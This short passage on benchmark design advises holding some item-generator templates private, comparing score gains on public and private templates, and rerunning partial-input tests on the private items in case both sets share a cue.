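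Designers can keep some of the generator's templates private to help interpret later gains in score. If a model improves on the public templates but not on equally difficult private ones, it has probably learned patterns specific to the public ones. If it improves on both, designers should rerun the partial-input tests on the private items too, because the two sets may share a cue.
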